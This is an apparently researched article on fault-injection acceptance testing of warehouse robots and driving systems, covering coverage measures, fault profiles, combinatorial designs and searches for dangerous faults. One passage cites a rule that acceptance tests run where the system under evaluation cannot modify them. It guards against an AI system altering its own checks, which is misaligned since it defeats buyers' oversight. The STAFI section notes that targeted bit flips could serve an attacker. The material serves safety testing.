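# Fault injection as an acceptance test for autonomous systems before purchase

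## What fault injection is and how a buyer would use it

Fault injection is a test in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a system and watch how it responds. Engineers developed it for computers that have to keep working when a part breaks, and now also apply it to vehicles, robots and software. A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take a product and pay for it. Using fault injection as an acceptance test lets a buyer learn, before paying, how an autonomous system behaves when its inputs are faulty.

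A logistics company is about to buy fifty mobile robots to carry pallets around a warehouse. The vendor brings one to the site. All morning it drives its routes, stops for people and docks where it should. In the afternoon the buyer's engineer sticks tape over the front camera while the robot is moving, then pushes a dummy into the aisle ahead of it. The robot may stop, raise an alarm about the camera and wait. It may slow to walking pace and continue using only its laser scanner. Or it may keep going at full speed, with its status light still green, and knock the dummy over.

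*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the usual terms. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a failure is an event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service. In this test, the tape over the front camera is the fault, the empty aisle in the robot's internal map is the error, and the collision with the dummy is the failure. A fault doesn't always cause an error, nor does an error always cause a failure. If the robot is reversing on its rear camera, the tape stays dormant and no error arises. If the laser scanner detects the dummy in time, the error in the map doesn't cause a collision.

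Avizienis and colleagues note that an external fault does harm only where the system already has a weakness that lets it in, and they class that weakness as an internal fault. The buyer applied the tape, but the missing check for a black image is the vendor's responsibility, and the vendor can repair it.

A vendor might object that a taped lens is not a fault. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers equipment that malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but is inadequate for the conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains that rain or fog in front of a working sensor falls under ISO 21448 and is a "fault" only in a broad sense. The paper uses the broad sense because both kinds of problem corrupt the sensor's output. A buyer has good reason to do the same, since a dusty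 lens can endanger a pedestrian as much as a cracked one.

The robot that slows down and relies on its scanner has entered a degraded mode, in which it still provides part of its service. Strictly, this is a partial failure, though many buyers would welcome it. The robot with the green light has produced a silent failure, which is a wrong result with no sign that anything is wrong.

### The four parts of an experiment

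Applying one strip of tape once gives only anecdotal evidence. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (1990), by Jean Arlat and colleagues at LAAS, a French research laboratory in Toulouse, set out the standard structure for fault injection. They worked on fault-tolerant computers, but the scheme also fits a robot fairly well. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) restated it as four sets, which engineers abbreviate to FARM: the faults injected (F), the activity that exercises the system meanwhile (A), the readings taken (R) and the measures computed from them (M).

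In the warehouse, F might include a fully taped camera, a half-taped one and a smeared one. Each entry also needs an injection point, which is the place where the fault enters. For tape, this is the outside of the lens.

The activity matters because a fault has no effect on a system that is not using the affected part, as when someone tapes over the camera of a parked robot. The buyer therefore also lists situations, such as a full-speed run down an empty aisle, a crossing with people on foot, and a docking manoeuvre. The list should include different lighting conditions, such as an overcast morning and low winter sun. MiR's *Evaluate environment*, a guide for sites that use its mobile robots, warns that bright sunlight and reflective objects can make a robot detect things that do not exist or miss things that do, and advises planners to allow for the time of day and the season. To keep bias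 small, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both faults and activities at random from those that the system will meet in operation.

The readings record whether and when the fault became active, the system signalled an error, and the system delivered proper service. The time from injection to activation is the fault's dormancy, and the time from activation to detection is the latency. Sometimes the system tolerates an error that it never detected, and this case deserves a buyer's attention. It was hard to diagnose on Delta-4, the distributed computer architecture being evaluated, because the error might still have been hidden in the system or a mechanism that nobody was observing might have removed it. Similarly, a robot might miss the dummy only because its route happened to bend left, and an observer would mark the test as a pass.

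A buyer can take some measurements without access to the machine's internals. In F3265, a test method for driverless industrial vehicles from the standards body ASTM (2023), testers put a test piece in the vehicle's path and record when the vehicle stops and how much distance it needs. A buyer can run this test once with a clean camera and once with a taped one, then compare the results. Task completion alone is a poor measure because, as *RoboPRO* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, points out, a robot that shoves its way through a cabinet door still gets a perfect score on the usual success rate.

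The main measure is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault acceptably, given that the fault has occurred. Arlat and colleagues define it as a function of time. Let *p* be the statement that the buyer wants to come true, say "the robot has stopped and raised an alarm", and let *T* be the time from injection until it does. Then

C(t) = P(T ≤ t), with the estimate N(t) / n,

where *n* is the number of trials and *N(t)* the number in which *p* came true by time *t*. If the robot stops and raises the alarm within two seconds in 36 of 40 trials, the estimated coverage at two seconds is 0.9. For the eventual coverage the estimate errs on the low side, since an engineer who watches for ten seconds counts a robot that would have reacted in the eleventh as one that never reacted. The denominator needs care as well. Trials in which the fault never became active say nothing about how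 the robot copes with an active one, so buyer and vendor have to settle whether those count.

Coverage is conditional on the fault occurring, so a buyer also needs to know how often the fault occurs to forecast failures. Suppose a lens gets blocked once in every 500 hours of operation. Fifty robots working 4,000 hours a year each would then have 400 blocked lenses a year, and at a coverage of 0.9 they would mishandle about 40. The tape trials measure the coverage, but the fault rate has to come from another source, such as the maintenance records of a similar site.

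### Developers, certifiers and buyers

A developer can run the same trial for another purpose. Arlat and colleagues distinguish fault removal, where engineers inject faults to find and correct defects in the mechanisms meant to handle those faults, from fault forecasting, where they rate how well the mechanisms work. A developer who tapes a camera mostly wants to find the bug, fix it and repeat the test, while a buyer wants a rating of the machine as it stands. Avizienis and colleagues place acceptance at the point where development ends and use begins, with the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests.

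Fault injection suits testing before purchase because it needs no access to the design. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, contrast it with formal methods, which prove properties of a mathematical model that may not fully match the real system. Engineers can inject faults into the complete system and follow the effects from end to end. Farooqui and Sangchoolie also note that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommend fault injection.

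Certification is a judgement by a regulator or an accredited body that a product meets a published standard. The standard is the same for every customer, so the certifier does not assess this warehouse, with its skylights and shrink-wrapped pallets. Often there is no certificate. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey, only 24% of the 41 developers who answered the question reported that their system had been certified, and the standards they listed included internal ones. The sample is small, but a buyer should still ask what a vendor means by "certified".

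Monitoring after delivery catches problems that nobody thought to inject, but only on the buyer's premises and after payment. The product may also change during monitoring. Avizienis and colleagues treat every modification during use as part of development, and a later software update can invalidate a trial's results.

Robot buyers run acceptance tests, and a guide to robot test methods from NIST, the US standards institute, has a passage on testing at delivery. These tests tend to start with a robot that is working properly. *UGV acceptance testing* (Kramer and Murphy, 2006) proposed a six-hour endurance test for customers buying small ground robots, in which a program worked every component, alone and in combination. MiR's *Received Product Inspection Checklist* has the customer inspect the laser scanners for damage and contamination, then drive the robot slowly at a test object to confirm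 that it detects people. The detection check is therefore done with clean scanners, although MiR's own site guide warns about sunlight and glass.

### What is peculiar to the buyer

The buyer usually gets a closed machine. An engineer can tape its lenses, shine lamps at them, block its route or unplug the site's wireless network, but cannot corrupt a variable in the planning software or see that the dummy is missing from the robot's map. The buyer can observe the fault and the failure, but not the error that connects them unless the vendor hands over logs. This limits what a pass can establish. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) treated AI programs as suppliers of working models of physical equipment and put those models through an acceptance procedure. The behavioural check could not distinguish between two models that lost energy by different physical mechanisms,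 and it also passed a model that created energy from nothing. Similarly, a buyer watching from the aisle could not distinguish a robot that stopped because it detected a black image from one that stopped for an unrelated reason.

A buyer also has limited time for testing. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that direct mobile robots, and the tests ran more slowly as they became more realistic. Eight parallel workers ran 950 episodes an hour in a text-only simulation and about 87 in a simulator with cameras and motion. On the physical robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, the team ran fifteen task trials in total. A buyer with one robot on site for three days has time for closer to fifteen trials than 950.

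Methods from neighbouring fields can help. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the real control computer against a simulated world, so testers can inject many sensor faults in real time without wrecking a vehicle, as in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025). Chaos engineering, which injects failures into running software services, provides experience in testing whole systems while they work. Red teams, people or programs that look for failures as an intelligent attacker would, find combinations of faults that a list of likely faults leaves out.

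The vendor wants to pass, and may pick the unit, adjust its settings the night before and keep an engineer beside it with a laptop. This need not be dishonest, but it makes the trial less like ordinary use. For software agents, *DelegateEval* (2026) requires that acceptance tests of delivered code run in an independent environment which the system under evaluation cannot modify, and that high scores elsewhere cannot offset a confirmed failure on a necessary condition. Both rules also apply to robots. The buyer controls the floor, the tape and the stopwatch, and a robot that runs over a test dummy once fails even if it docks perfectly forty times.

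After the test, the buyer can accept the robots, reject them or renegotiate. Renegotiation is probably more common than the word "test" suggests, because many results reveal problems that don't justify rejection. For example, a robot that halts whenever its camera gets dirty is safe but expensive to run, so the parties might agree on a lower price, a cleaning schedule or a contract that excludes dusty areas.

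### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

An ordinary demonstration rarely contains a fault. If a lens gets blocked once every 500 hours on average, an eight-hour trial has about a 1.6% chance of including a blockage. The buyer would have to infer how the system behaves with faults from how it behaves without them, and existing measurements give little support for that inference.

Forklifts and cleaning crews often knock cameras out of line. *OA-WAM* (2026) tested three neural-network controllers on a real robot arm, changing one condition at a time. In one test, the experimenters moved the external camera without updating the controllers for the new position. Half the trials shifted it sideways with a 15-degree turn, and half raised it with a 10-degree tilt. The best controller fell from 19 successes in 20 to 15 on one task and from 20 to 14 on another. The other two lost between 35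 and 50 percentage points. Twenty trials per condition give only rough figures, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six robot models averaged 58% success when the camera viewpoint changed, and the steadiest model lost 11 points across all the disturbances.

Two products can also perform equally well in a demonstration but differ when faults occur. Hübel and colleagues ran their agents through 161 tasks, first without faults and then with injected ones such as blocked routes and false reports of arrival. With a mid-sized language model, two of the agents tied at 62.9% without faults and scored 56.7% and 54.9% with them, a gap of only nine episodes out of 483. The contrast was clearer with a smaller model, where faults lowered the scores of three agent designs by 2.3, 3.9 and 9.0 points. One pair of runs shows how such differences arise. Both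 agents could complete a breakfast task, and both received identical observations until the experimenters blocked the route. One then changed its viewpoint and finished, while the other retried the blocked approach until it used up its action budget.

Pickle Robot, a maker of warehouse robots, concedes in its slides (2025) that nobody can test an AI-based handling system against a theory of how it works, so the test has to represent actual operating conditions.

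*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) makes an early case for fault injection in autonomous vehicles. New York's taxis drove some 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, about one per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would need roughly 401 million test miles without a critical crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Koopman and Wagner called even that optimistic, because it assumes that the test miles are representative. Machine learning makes validation harder because the training data serve as the system's real requirements. If a moderately rare case is missing from them, the vehicle may do something that no engineer would predict. Thousands of uneventful miles don't rule out such failures, so Koopman and Wagner advised using fault injection to create rare, unexpected conditions during testing.

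Fault injection meant feeding the software's interfaces valid values mixed with exceptional ones, such as "not a number" where the program expects a speed, a corrupted message on the vehicle's data network, or a damaged laser scan. A separate safety monitor determined whether the vehicle had passed. Robots in a project at NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, failed when clocks jumped backwards, when old data arrived as if it were new, and when lists of perceived objects changed at the wrong moment. According to Koopman and Wagner, such tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing has missed, including a lack of needed redundancy.

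They gave no counts, so the comparison with field testing rests on their experience. Many of their injection points are also inside the software, which a buyer can seldom reach. Later work has injected faults at the sensors of a complete driving system, which is closer to a buyer's position. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) did this with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and caused safety violations with both camera and LiDAR (laser ranging) faults. A line fault in the LiDAR caused about 51 violations on average, while a change in lens brightness caused 0.5. A buyer who had tested only the brightness change would have concluded that Apollo copes well with faulty sensors.

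## Choosing which faults to inject

The Apollo results depended heavily on the choice of fault, so a buyer should choose faults systematically. Before the trial, the buyer draws up a fault profile, which lists the faults to inject and the severity, duration and relative frequency of each.

### Building a fault profile

A hazard analysis starts from the accidents the buyer wants to avoid and works back to the conditions that could produce them. In one common method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts ask which of a controller's commands become unsafe and when. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used STPA to derive short rules for a car in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. For example, accelerating is unsafe when the car is gaining on the vehicle ahead and would cross the gap in less than about 2.5 seconds at its current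 speed. For a delivery robot, an analyst might write that moving off is unsafe while someone stands within a metre of the front bumper. The analyst would then list whatever could make the robot move off anyway, such as a covered camera or a laser scanner knocked so that it tilts upwards.

Incident records reveal faults that the analyst would not have thought of. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built a fault list for simulated robot arms from published reports of hazards and failures. They used only reports that described a clear safety consequence or a safety condition checkable during a run. They grouped reports with similar causes and effects into classes and matched each class to one or more injectable faults. Two experts independently reviewed the assignments. The final list had eight faults, including hiding the target object from the camera, swapping two roles in an instruction,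 changing an object's friction and delaying the commands to one arm. Researchers have also used incidents on tool servers to build a fault profile for software agents. A buyer can build a similar list from repair logs, near-miss reports and complaints from a comparable site.

Some faults on the list will not apply to a particular machine or task. Tian and colleagues checked beforehand that each fault applied (a badly timed handover needs two arms) and that the simulator could run the scene with the fault's settings. Of the 74 combinations of task, controller and fault that passed these checks, only 63 produced valid evidence when they ran. A buyer should also expect some planned injections to fail, for example because tape used to create a fault falls off, and leave time to repeat them.

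Which faults are worth testing then depends on the buyer's site. A robot in a covered shopping centre, for example, has little need for a test with low sun. To learn the site's conditions, someone can walk the routes at several times of day, log satellite reception, and note where the mobile network drops out and where puddles form.

The severity of each fault should be described in physical terms, such as "half the lens covered" or "position off by three metres". An engineer can reproduce those conditions, whereas a buyer and vendor could disagree about what "medium" means. Tian and colleagues defined each fault's settings in its own terms rather than on a common scale of low, medium and high.

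A fault's persistence is whether it is permanent, transient (one short episode) or intermittent (it comes and goes), and it can reverse the outcome of a test. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) corrupted the outputs of driving software from Nvidia and Baidu in simulation. When randomly chosen outputs were corrupted for a single camera frame, neither system got into danger, partly because new sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second and replaced the bad values. But thirty consecutive frames of full throttle, about four seconds, put Baidu's system, Apollo, in an unsafe state in a run where too little time remained to stop.

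The following profile is invented. It describes a robot that delivers parcels on city pavements.

| Type of fault | Severity | Persistence | Times per 1,000 operating hours | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun in the front camera | Sun within 10 degrees of the lens axis | Intermittent, as the robot turns | 40 | Route survey |
| Mobile data link lost | No connection for 60 seconds | Transient | 30 | Network logs |
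| Satellite position wrong | 3 metres off for 30 seconds | Transient | 25 | Route survey |
| Front camera dirty | Half the lens covered | Permanent until cleaned | 4 | Cleaning log of a similar fleet |
| Laser scanner misaligned | Tilted 5 degrees upwards | Permanent until repaired | 0.9 | Repair records |
| Wheel-speed sensor stuck | Reads zero | Permanent until repaired | 0.1 | Vendor's repair records |

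The frequencies in a real profile would be rough, especially for rare faults, which a fleet may have seen once or never. Recording the source of each number helps, because a vendor benefits from low ones.

Engineers usually choose a fault's type, location and timing by hand, but language models can speed up this work. In *FaultGene* (2026), which concerns hardware-in-the-loop tests of driving software, a fine-tuned model prepared the scenarios for one fault type in ten minutes, compared with an estimated twelve hours by hand. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, models wrote fault test cases from a car's written safety requirements, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and spurious items) of 97.5%. Test cases written this way probably miss faults that the requirements omit, so somebody still has to check them against the site and the incident records.

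*FaultGene* also found that flipped bits generally did the least harm in the perception software, more in the planner and the most in the control software, which acts directly on steering and brakes. A buyer who tests with tape and lamps is injecting faults at the perception end, where the later stages have the best chance of absorbing an error. Good results from those tests are therefore weak evidence that the system can handle a fault in the planner or control software.

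### Combinations of faults

A delivery robot may cope with a dirty camera by relying on its laser scanner, and with a misaligned scanner by relying on its camera. With both faults at once, it may see nothing. Tests of single faults cannot reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six faults that are each present or absent give 64 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

Combinatorial testing reduces that number by requiring only that every pair of settings occur together in at least one run. Take four faults from the profile. There are 16 ways to switch them on and off. They form six pairs, and each pair has four possible settings (neither fault, only the first, only the second, both), so there are 24 pair settings to cover. Five runs are enough:

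| Run | Camera dirty | Position wrong | Data link lost | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

For the camera and the data link, run 1 has neither fault, run 2 has only the lost link, run 4 has only the dirty camera, and runs 3 and 5 have both. The runs also cover all four combinations for each of the other five pairs.

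The savings increase with size. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, give the example of software that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests cover every pair. For ten on/off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of three, instead of 1,024 for everything. The number of tests grows roughly as

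v^t log n,

where *n* is the number of factors, *v* the number of values each can take, and *t* the number of factors that must occur together. Adding another fault to the list is therefore cheap, while adding severity levels or moving from pairs to triples is expensive. Random choice is less economical. With ten factors of four values each, a designed set covers all triples in 151 tests, and a random set needs more than 900.

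The same arithmetic also works for checking a vendor's existing test list. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* starts with four tests of four on/off variables, which cover 19 of the 24 possible settings of variable pairs, and adds three tests to cover the rest. The total is seven tests, compared with five for a new design, but the vendor keeps its existing results.

The argument for stopping at pairs or triples rests on studies of past failures. NIST researchers examined failures in medical devices, a browser, a server and a NASA database, and found that few conditions had to coincide to trigger them. One medical device failed only when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. In the NASA database, 67% of failures needed only one value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two and 98% at most three. None of the failures they studied needed more than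 six factors. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* recommends testing combinations of four to six for strong assurance, though few buyers can run that many tests on a physical robot.

These figures come from conventional software, so it is unclear how far they apply to machines that use neural networks for vision. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes testing systems with neural networks as an unsolved problem, and mentions a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that required four factors together: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Tests covering every pair of factors could easily have missed this combination. There is some encouraging evidence from driving functions. In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, which NIST quotes, tests covering all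 triples found every type of fault under study, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment.

In physical trials, more often than in software tests, one fault can hide another. If the dirty camera makes the robot stop at the kerb, the data link failure a minute later has no effect. The table still lists the pair as covered, although nobody has seen the two faults act together. Also, when run 2 ends in a collision, any of three faults may have caused it. A sensible buyer therefore tests each fault alone first, which brings the total for the four faults above to nine runs, still fewer than 16.

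### Searching for the worst cases

An automated search concentrates the runs where faults are predicted to cause damage, while a covering design spreads them evenly over the possibilities. The standard example of such a search is DriveFI, a tool built by Jha and colleagues. It looks for a single corrupted value, at a single moment, that turns a safe driving situation into a dangerous one. Strictly, such a value is an error, but Jha and colleagues use "fault" for both faults and errors.

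Their measure of danger is a margin in metres. Let d_safe be the distance that the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. The margin is

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

and the car is safe while δ is above zero, both along the road and sideways. A car with 60 metres of clear road that needs 50 metres to stop has a margin of 10 metres. If a burst of throttle raised the stopping distance to 62 metres, the margin would be minus 2.

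The team built a Bayesian network to predict such changes without simulating each one. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probable value depends on the variables that point to it. The arrows followed the flow of data in the driving software, from the perceived world and the car's measured motion to the planned commands and then to throttle, brake and steering. The team repeated the diagram for three successive time steps and linked the copies so that a command at one step affected the motion at the next. They fitted the probabilities to simulator runs with and without random faults.

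The search then went through these steps:

1. Run the driving scenario without faults and record every variable at every frame.
2. At one frame, pick a candidate fault *f*, such as throttle at maximum or a pedestrian deleted from the list of obstacles.
3. Set that variable to its corrupted value in the network and cut the arrows leading into it, because the injection now determines the value. Keep the recorded values of the variables that the change cannot affect.
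4. Compute the most likely position, speed, heading and steering angle one step later.
5. Work out the new stopping distance from the equations of motion, and from it the new margin, δ_do(f).
6. Put the fault on the critical list if δ > 0 and δ_do(f) ≤ 0.
7. Inject every fault on the list in the full simulator to see whether the danger is real.

Steps 3 and 4 are a counterfactual query about what the car would have done in this recorded situation if one value had been different. A simple correlation between throttle and crashes could not answer it.

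One driving scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, which gave 98,400 candidate faults. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The search took under four hours to select 561 critical faults across three scenarios driven by Apollo. Simulating those took about 54 more hours and confirmed 460 (82%) as hazards. In 95% of the hazards the accident involved a pedestrian, and in the rest the car left its lane. Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speed-up, which excludes the time spent simulating the selected faults. Including that time, the speed-up is still at least 250-fold.

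By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. This comparison slightly overstates the search's advantage, because the random experiments included 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor that ran Nvidia's software, whereas the search altered the outputs of Apollo's modules. If the 460 confirmed faults were the only dangerous ones among Apollo's 295,200 candidates, 5,000 uniformly random draws from those candidates would have found about eight, but would still have taken a month of simulation.

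The critical faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 frames. They typically came when the software first registered a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, or in bends with no vehicle ahead to follow. The search found no critical fault in the scenario where every other vehicle kept to another lane. A buyer can use this finding without a Bayesian network. The engineer should cover the robot's camera just as the dummy steps out, because covering it on an empty stretch of pavement tests very little.

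Running DriveFI itself is harder, because the team had to modify and recompile the driving software. A buyer could ask the vendor or an independent laboratory to do this and then repeat a few of the worst cases on site. The list also does not contain every dangerous fault. The network is a simplified model that predicts only one step ahead, and nobody ran all the candidate faults to count the dangerous ones it missed.

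Zhao and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2026 to the neural network in openpilot, a production driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Their tool, STAFI, flips two bits in the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Radiation or low voltage can flip bits in memory, and common error-correcting memory cannot repair two at once. A system of this size has more than 53 billion possible double flips. STAFI first ranks the weights by their estimated influence on the predicted path and selects the top hundred. It tries flipping bits within those weights, keeps the flip that pushes the path furthest in a chosen direction, and repeats this for the second bit. During the drive, it applies the flips at a moment that the STPA rules mark as dangerous.

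In 400 simulated drives, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 42.25% and left its lane in 76.00%. The strongest baseline, which picked bits at random from the 20 most influential weights and injected them at a random time, reached 3.00% and 1.00%. The headline result of 29.56 times more hazard-causing faults matches the ratio of the summed percentages, 118.25 to 4. This ratio is fragile because the denominator is so small. The car also left its lane in 1% of the drives without any fault, so the baseline's bit flips may not have caused any of its lane departures. The absolute difference is still very large. Most of it came from the choice of bits, since the same selection method with random timing gave 31% and 68%.

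STAFI does not cover sensor faults. Radiation is very unlikely to hit exactly these two bits, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip could target them.

Genetic algorithms need less knowledge of the software. They score each test case in a population, then form the next generation by mixing and altering the settings of the high scorers. Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a lightweight vehicle simulator. Each case had 23 settings, such as the position of an obstacle, when speed messages began to disappear and the false values in position messages. The algorithm rewarded severe failures, an even mix of failure types and cases unlike earlier ones. Without the last two rewards, it might have found one weakness and kept producing variations of it. The vehicle reached its goal in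 many of the 20 random cases in the first generation, but in none by the fifteenth generation.

The user sets the severity scores, which guide the search. Hickey and colleagues gave a software crash 1.0, a collision 0.9, standing still 0.8 and a timeout 0.6. A buyer whose robots work among pedestrians would presumably score collisions highest.

In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (2026), Hickey and Vlahopoulos extended the method to the Robotics Technology Kernel, autonomy software for US Army ground vehicles. In a simulated convoy, the following vehicle ran the kernel while the algorithm blocked its GPS, shifted the reported position or let it drift. A shift of 1.1 metres with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause failure. The algorithm found many more failure conditions than random injection did. Each run was scored against one without faults, so a mission that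 the vehicle barely completed did not count as a clean one. The tool alters messages and network packets between programs without changing the autonomy software, so it is more practical for a buyer than DriveFI.

### Exceptional values

A simpler method is to inject awkward values from a dictionary, as NREC's Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA) does. The main paper on ASTAA, *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018), supplies the counts missing from an earlier paper by Koopman and Wagner, who also co-wrote this one.

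A robot's software modules exchange messages about position, speed, obstacles and commands. ASTAA intercepts these messages while the robot or its simulator is running, replaces selected fields and passes the rest on unchanged. Each test case is a rule that sets a particular field to a particular value in all messages of one type on one channel between two specified times. The values come from a dictionary that testers have built up over years, with entries such as infinity, the largest possible integer and NaN ("not a number"), which computers produce when a calculation has no valid result. A separate monitor checks for crashes, freezes and breaches of safety rules such as "the vehicle must not move while the emergency stop is engaged".

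Leaving most of the message traffic intact lets the robot start up and keep steering by its own feedback, so it is in a realistic state when the bad value arrives. For 133 bugs, the team could tell whether normal messages were also needed. Of these, 74 appeared only when suitable normal messages came before or after the bad one. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with the limit.

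Over five years the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned ground, air and sea vehicles. They analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of these projects. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message. Only 8% required repeated bad data. This agrees with NIST's finding that few conditions need to coincide, at least when counting only the values that the tester changes. Many of the bugs depended on 10 to 14 conditions if every field that had to lie in a certain range is counted, but normal operation already met most of these conditions.

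One robot compared its speed with a limit. When the speed was NaN, the comparison was false, as such comparisons with NaN always are, so the software never judged the robot too fast and it kept accelerating. In another case, ASTAA found that a robot arm had no limit on negative angles and could strike its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, but a few weeks later they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool at its end. Buyers may well hear the same objection from a vendor and can cite this case in reply.

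Most of the bugs would have been easy to prevent. Simple checks for impossible values would have stopped 58 of them, and checks for consistency between values would have stopped another 40. Both kinds of check would have missed 14. A buyer who finds an easily preventable bug can reasonably ask for a repair before delivery instead of a discount.

NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* recommends ASTAA for acceptance testing and notes that it needs no source code. The tester still needs access to the message traffic, which a buyer would have to negotiate. NREC is promoting its own tool, and Hutchison and colleagues made no controlled comparison with other methods. Most of the systems they tested were prototypes, so a finished product may contain fewer bugs of the kind they found.

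### Worst cases or a failure rate

Searches for dangerous faults do not measure failure rates. The 82% in DriveFI is the share of faults selected as dangerous that proved to be so. Even the share of critical faults among all candidates, about 0.2%, does not predict how often a system will fail, because it treats a deleted pedestrian and a jammed throttle as equally common. The same applies to the hazard percentages for openpilot.

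To forecast failures, the buyer has to sample faults in proportion to how often they occur in service. The invented profile has 100 faults per 1,000 hours in total. If the buyer draws 40 test runs at random in those proportions, about 16 will have low sun and 12 a lost data link. The misaligned laser scanner has a 30% chance of appearing at least once, and the stuck wheel sensor about 4%. But a fleet of 100 robots that each work 3,000 hours a year would have about 30 stuck wheel sensors annually. If each stuck sensor sent a robot into the road, the trial would very probably have missed the worst problem in the fleet.

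Testing each fault a fixed number of times and applying the frequencies afterwards avoids this. If fault *i* occurs f_i times per 1,000 hours and the robot's coverage for it is c_i, the expected number of mishandled faults per 1,000 hours is

Σ f_i (1 − c_i).

If the robot handles low sun correctly 99% of the time and never handles the stuck wheel sensor correctly, low sun contributes 0.4 mishandled faults per 1,000 hours and the wheel sensor 0.1. The buyer may still worry more about the wheel sensor, since a robot that misjudges its speed at a crossing does more harm than one that hesitates in the sun, so it helps to report the two figures separately and not only their sum. Each c_i is also estimated from a handful of runs and has a wide margin of error.

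The formula covers only faults on the list, and a search can find others. With three days and one robot, the buyer would do best to have the vendor, or preferably someone else, run the search in simulation beforehand, and to spend most of the physical runs on the profile and a few on the worst cases found. A failure in one of those few runs doesn't show how often the fault occurs, and the vendor will say that it could never happen in practice. Sometimes the buyer can measure the frequency. If the search shows that a position error of 1.1 metres with a slow drift takes the robot off the pavement, the buyer can carry a satellite receiver along the delivery routes for a week to measure how often errors of that size occur there, then add the fault to the profile with that frequency.

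## Degrading the sensors of vehicles and robots

If the fault profile requires half of the front lens to be covered, an engineer can black out half of every image in a recorded drive, do the same in a simulator, alter the camera signal on its way to the robot's real computer, or put tape on the lens. The tests become more expensive and closer to ordinary use roughly in that order.

### Corrupting recorded data

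The cheapest method needs a recording, the perception software and a program that damages the recording. The tester runs the software on the clean and damaged versions and compares the objects it detects in each. The vendor has to hand over the perception software or agree to process the buyer's recordings.

To imitate a noisy camera, the program adds a random number to each pixel:

I′(x, y) = I(x, y) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

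Here *I* is the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The program then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With σ at 0.1, about two thirds of the pixels in an area of brightness 0.5 end up between 0.4 and 0.6.

A blocked lens needs a mask. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, the source of the Apollo results above, models raindrops on a lens as

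I′ = (1 − L) · I + L · (t · I + (1 − t) · N).

The mask *L* is 1 where a streak of water covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere, *t* is the water's transparency, and *N* is random noise that imitates refraction. A pixel of brightness 0.8 keeps that value outside the streaks. Under a streak with t = 0.3 and N = 0.1, it drops to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Setting *t* and *N* to zero gives an opaque black patch, like tape.

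LiDAR data consist of points in space, so fog removes points instead of dimming pixels. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) simulates fog by keeping each point at distance *d* with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. It also adds false points near the car, because real droplets reflect the laser.

Possenti and colleagues give each graded fault four severity levels, each with preset parameters. The values below are invented to show how such a scale works.

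| Level | Noise σ | Share of lens covered | LiDAR α, per metre | Points left at 10 m | Points left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.05 | 10% | 0.005 | 95% | 78% |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 25% | 0.01 | 90% | 61% |
| Severe | 0.20 | 50% | 0.02 | 82% | 37% |
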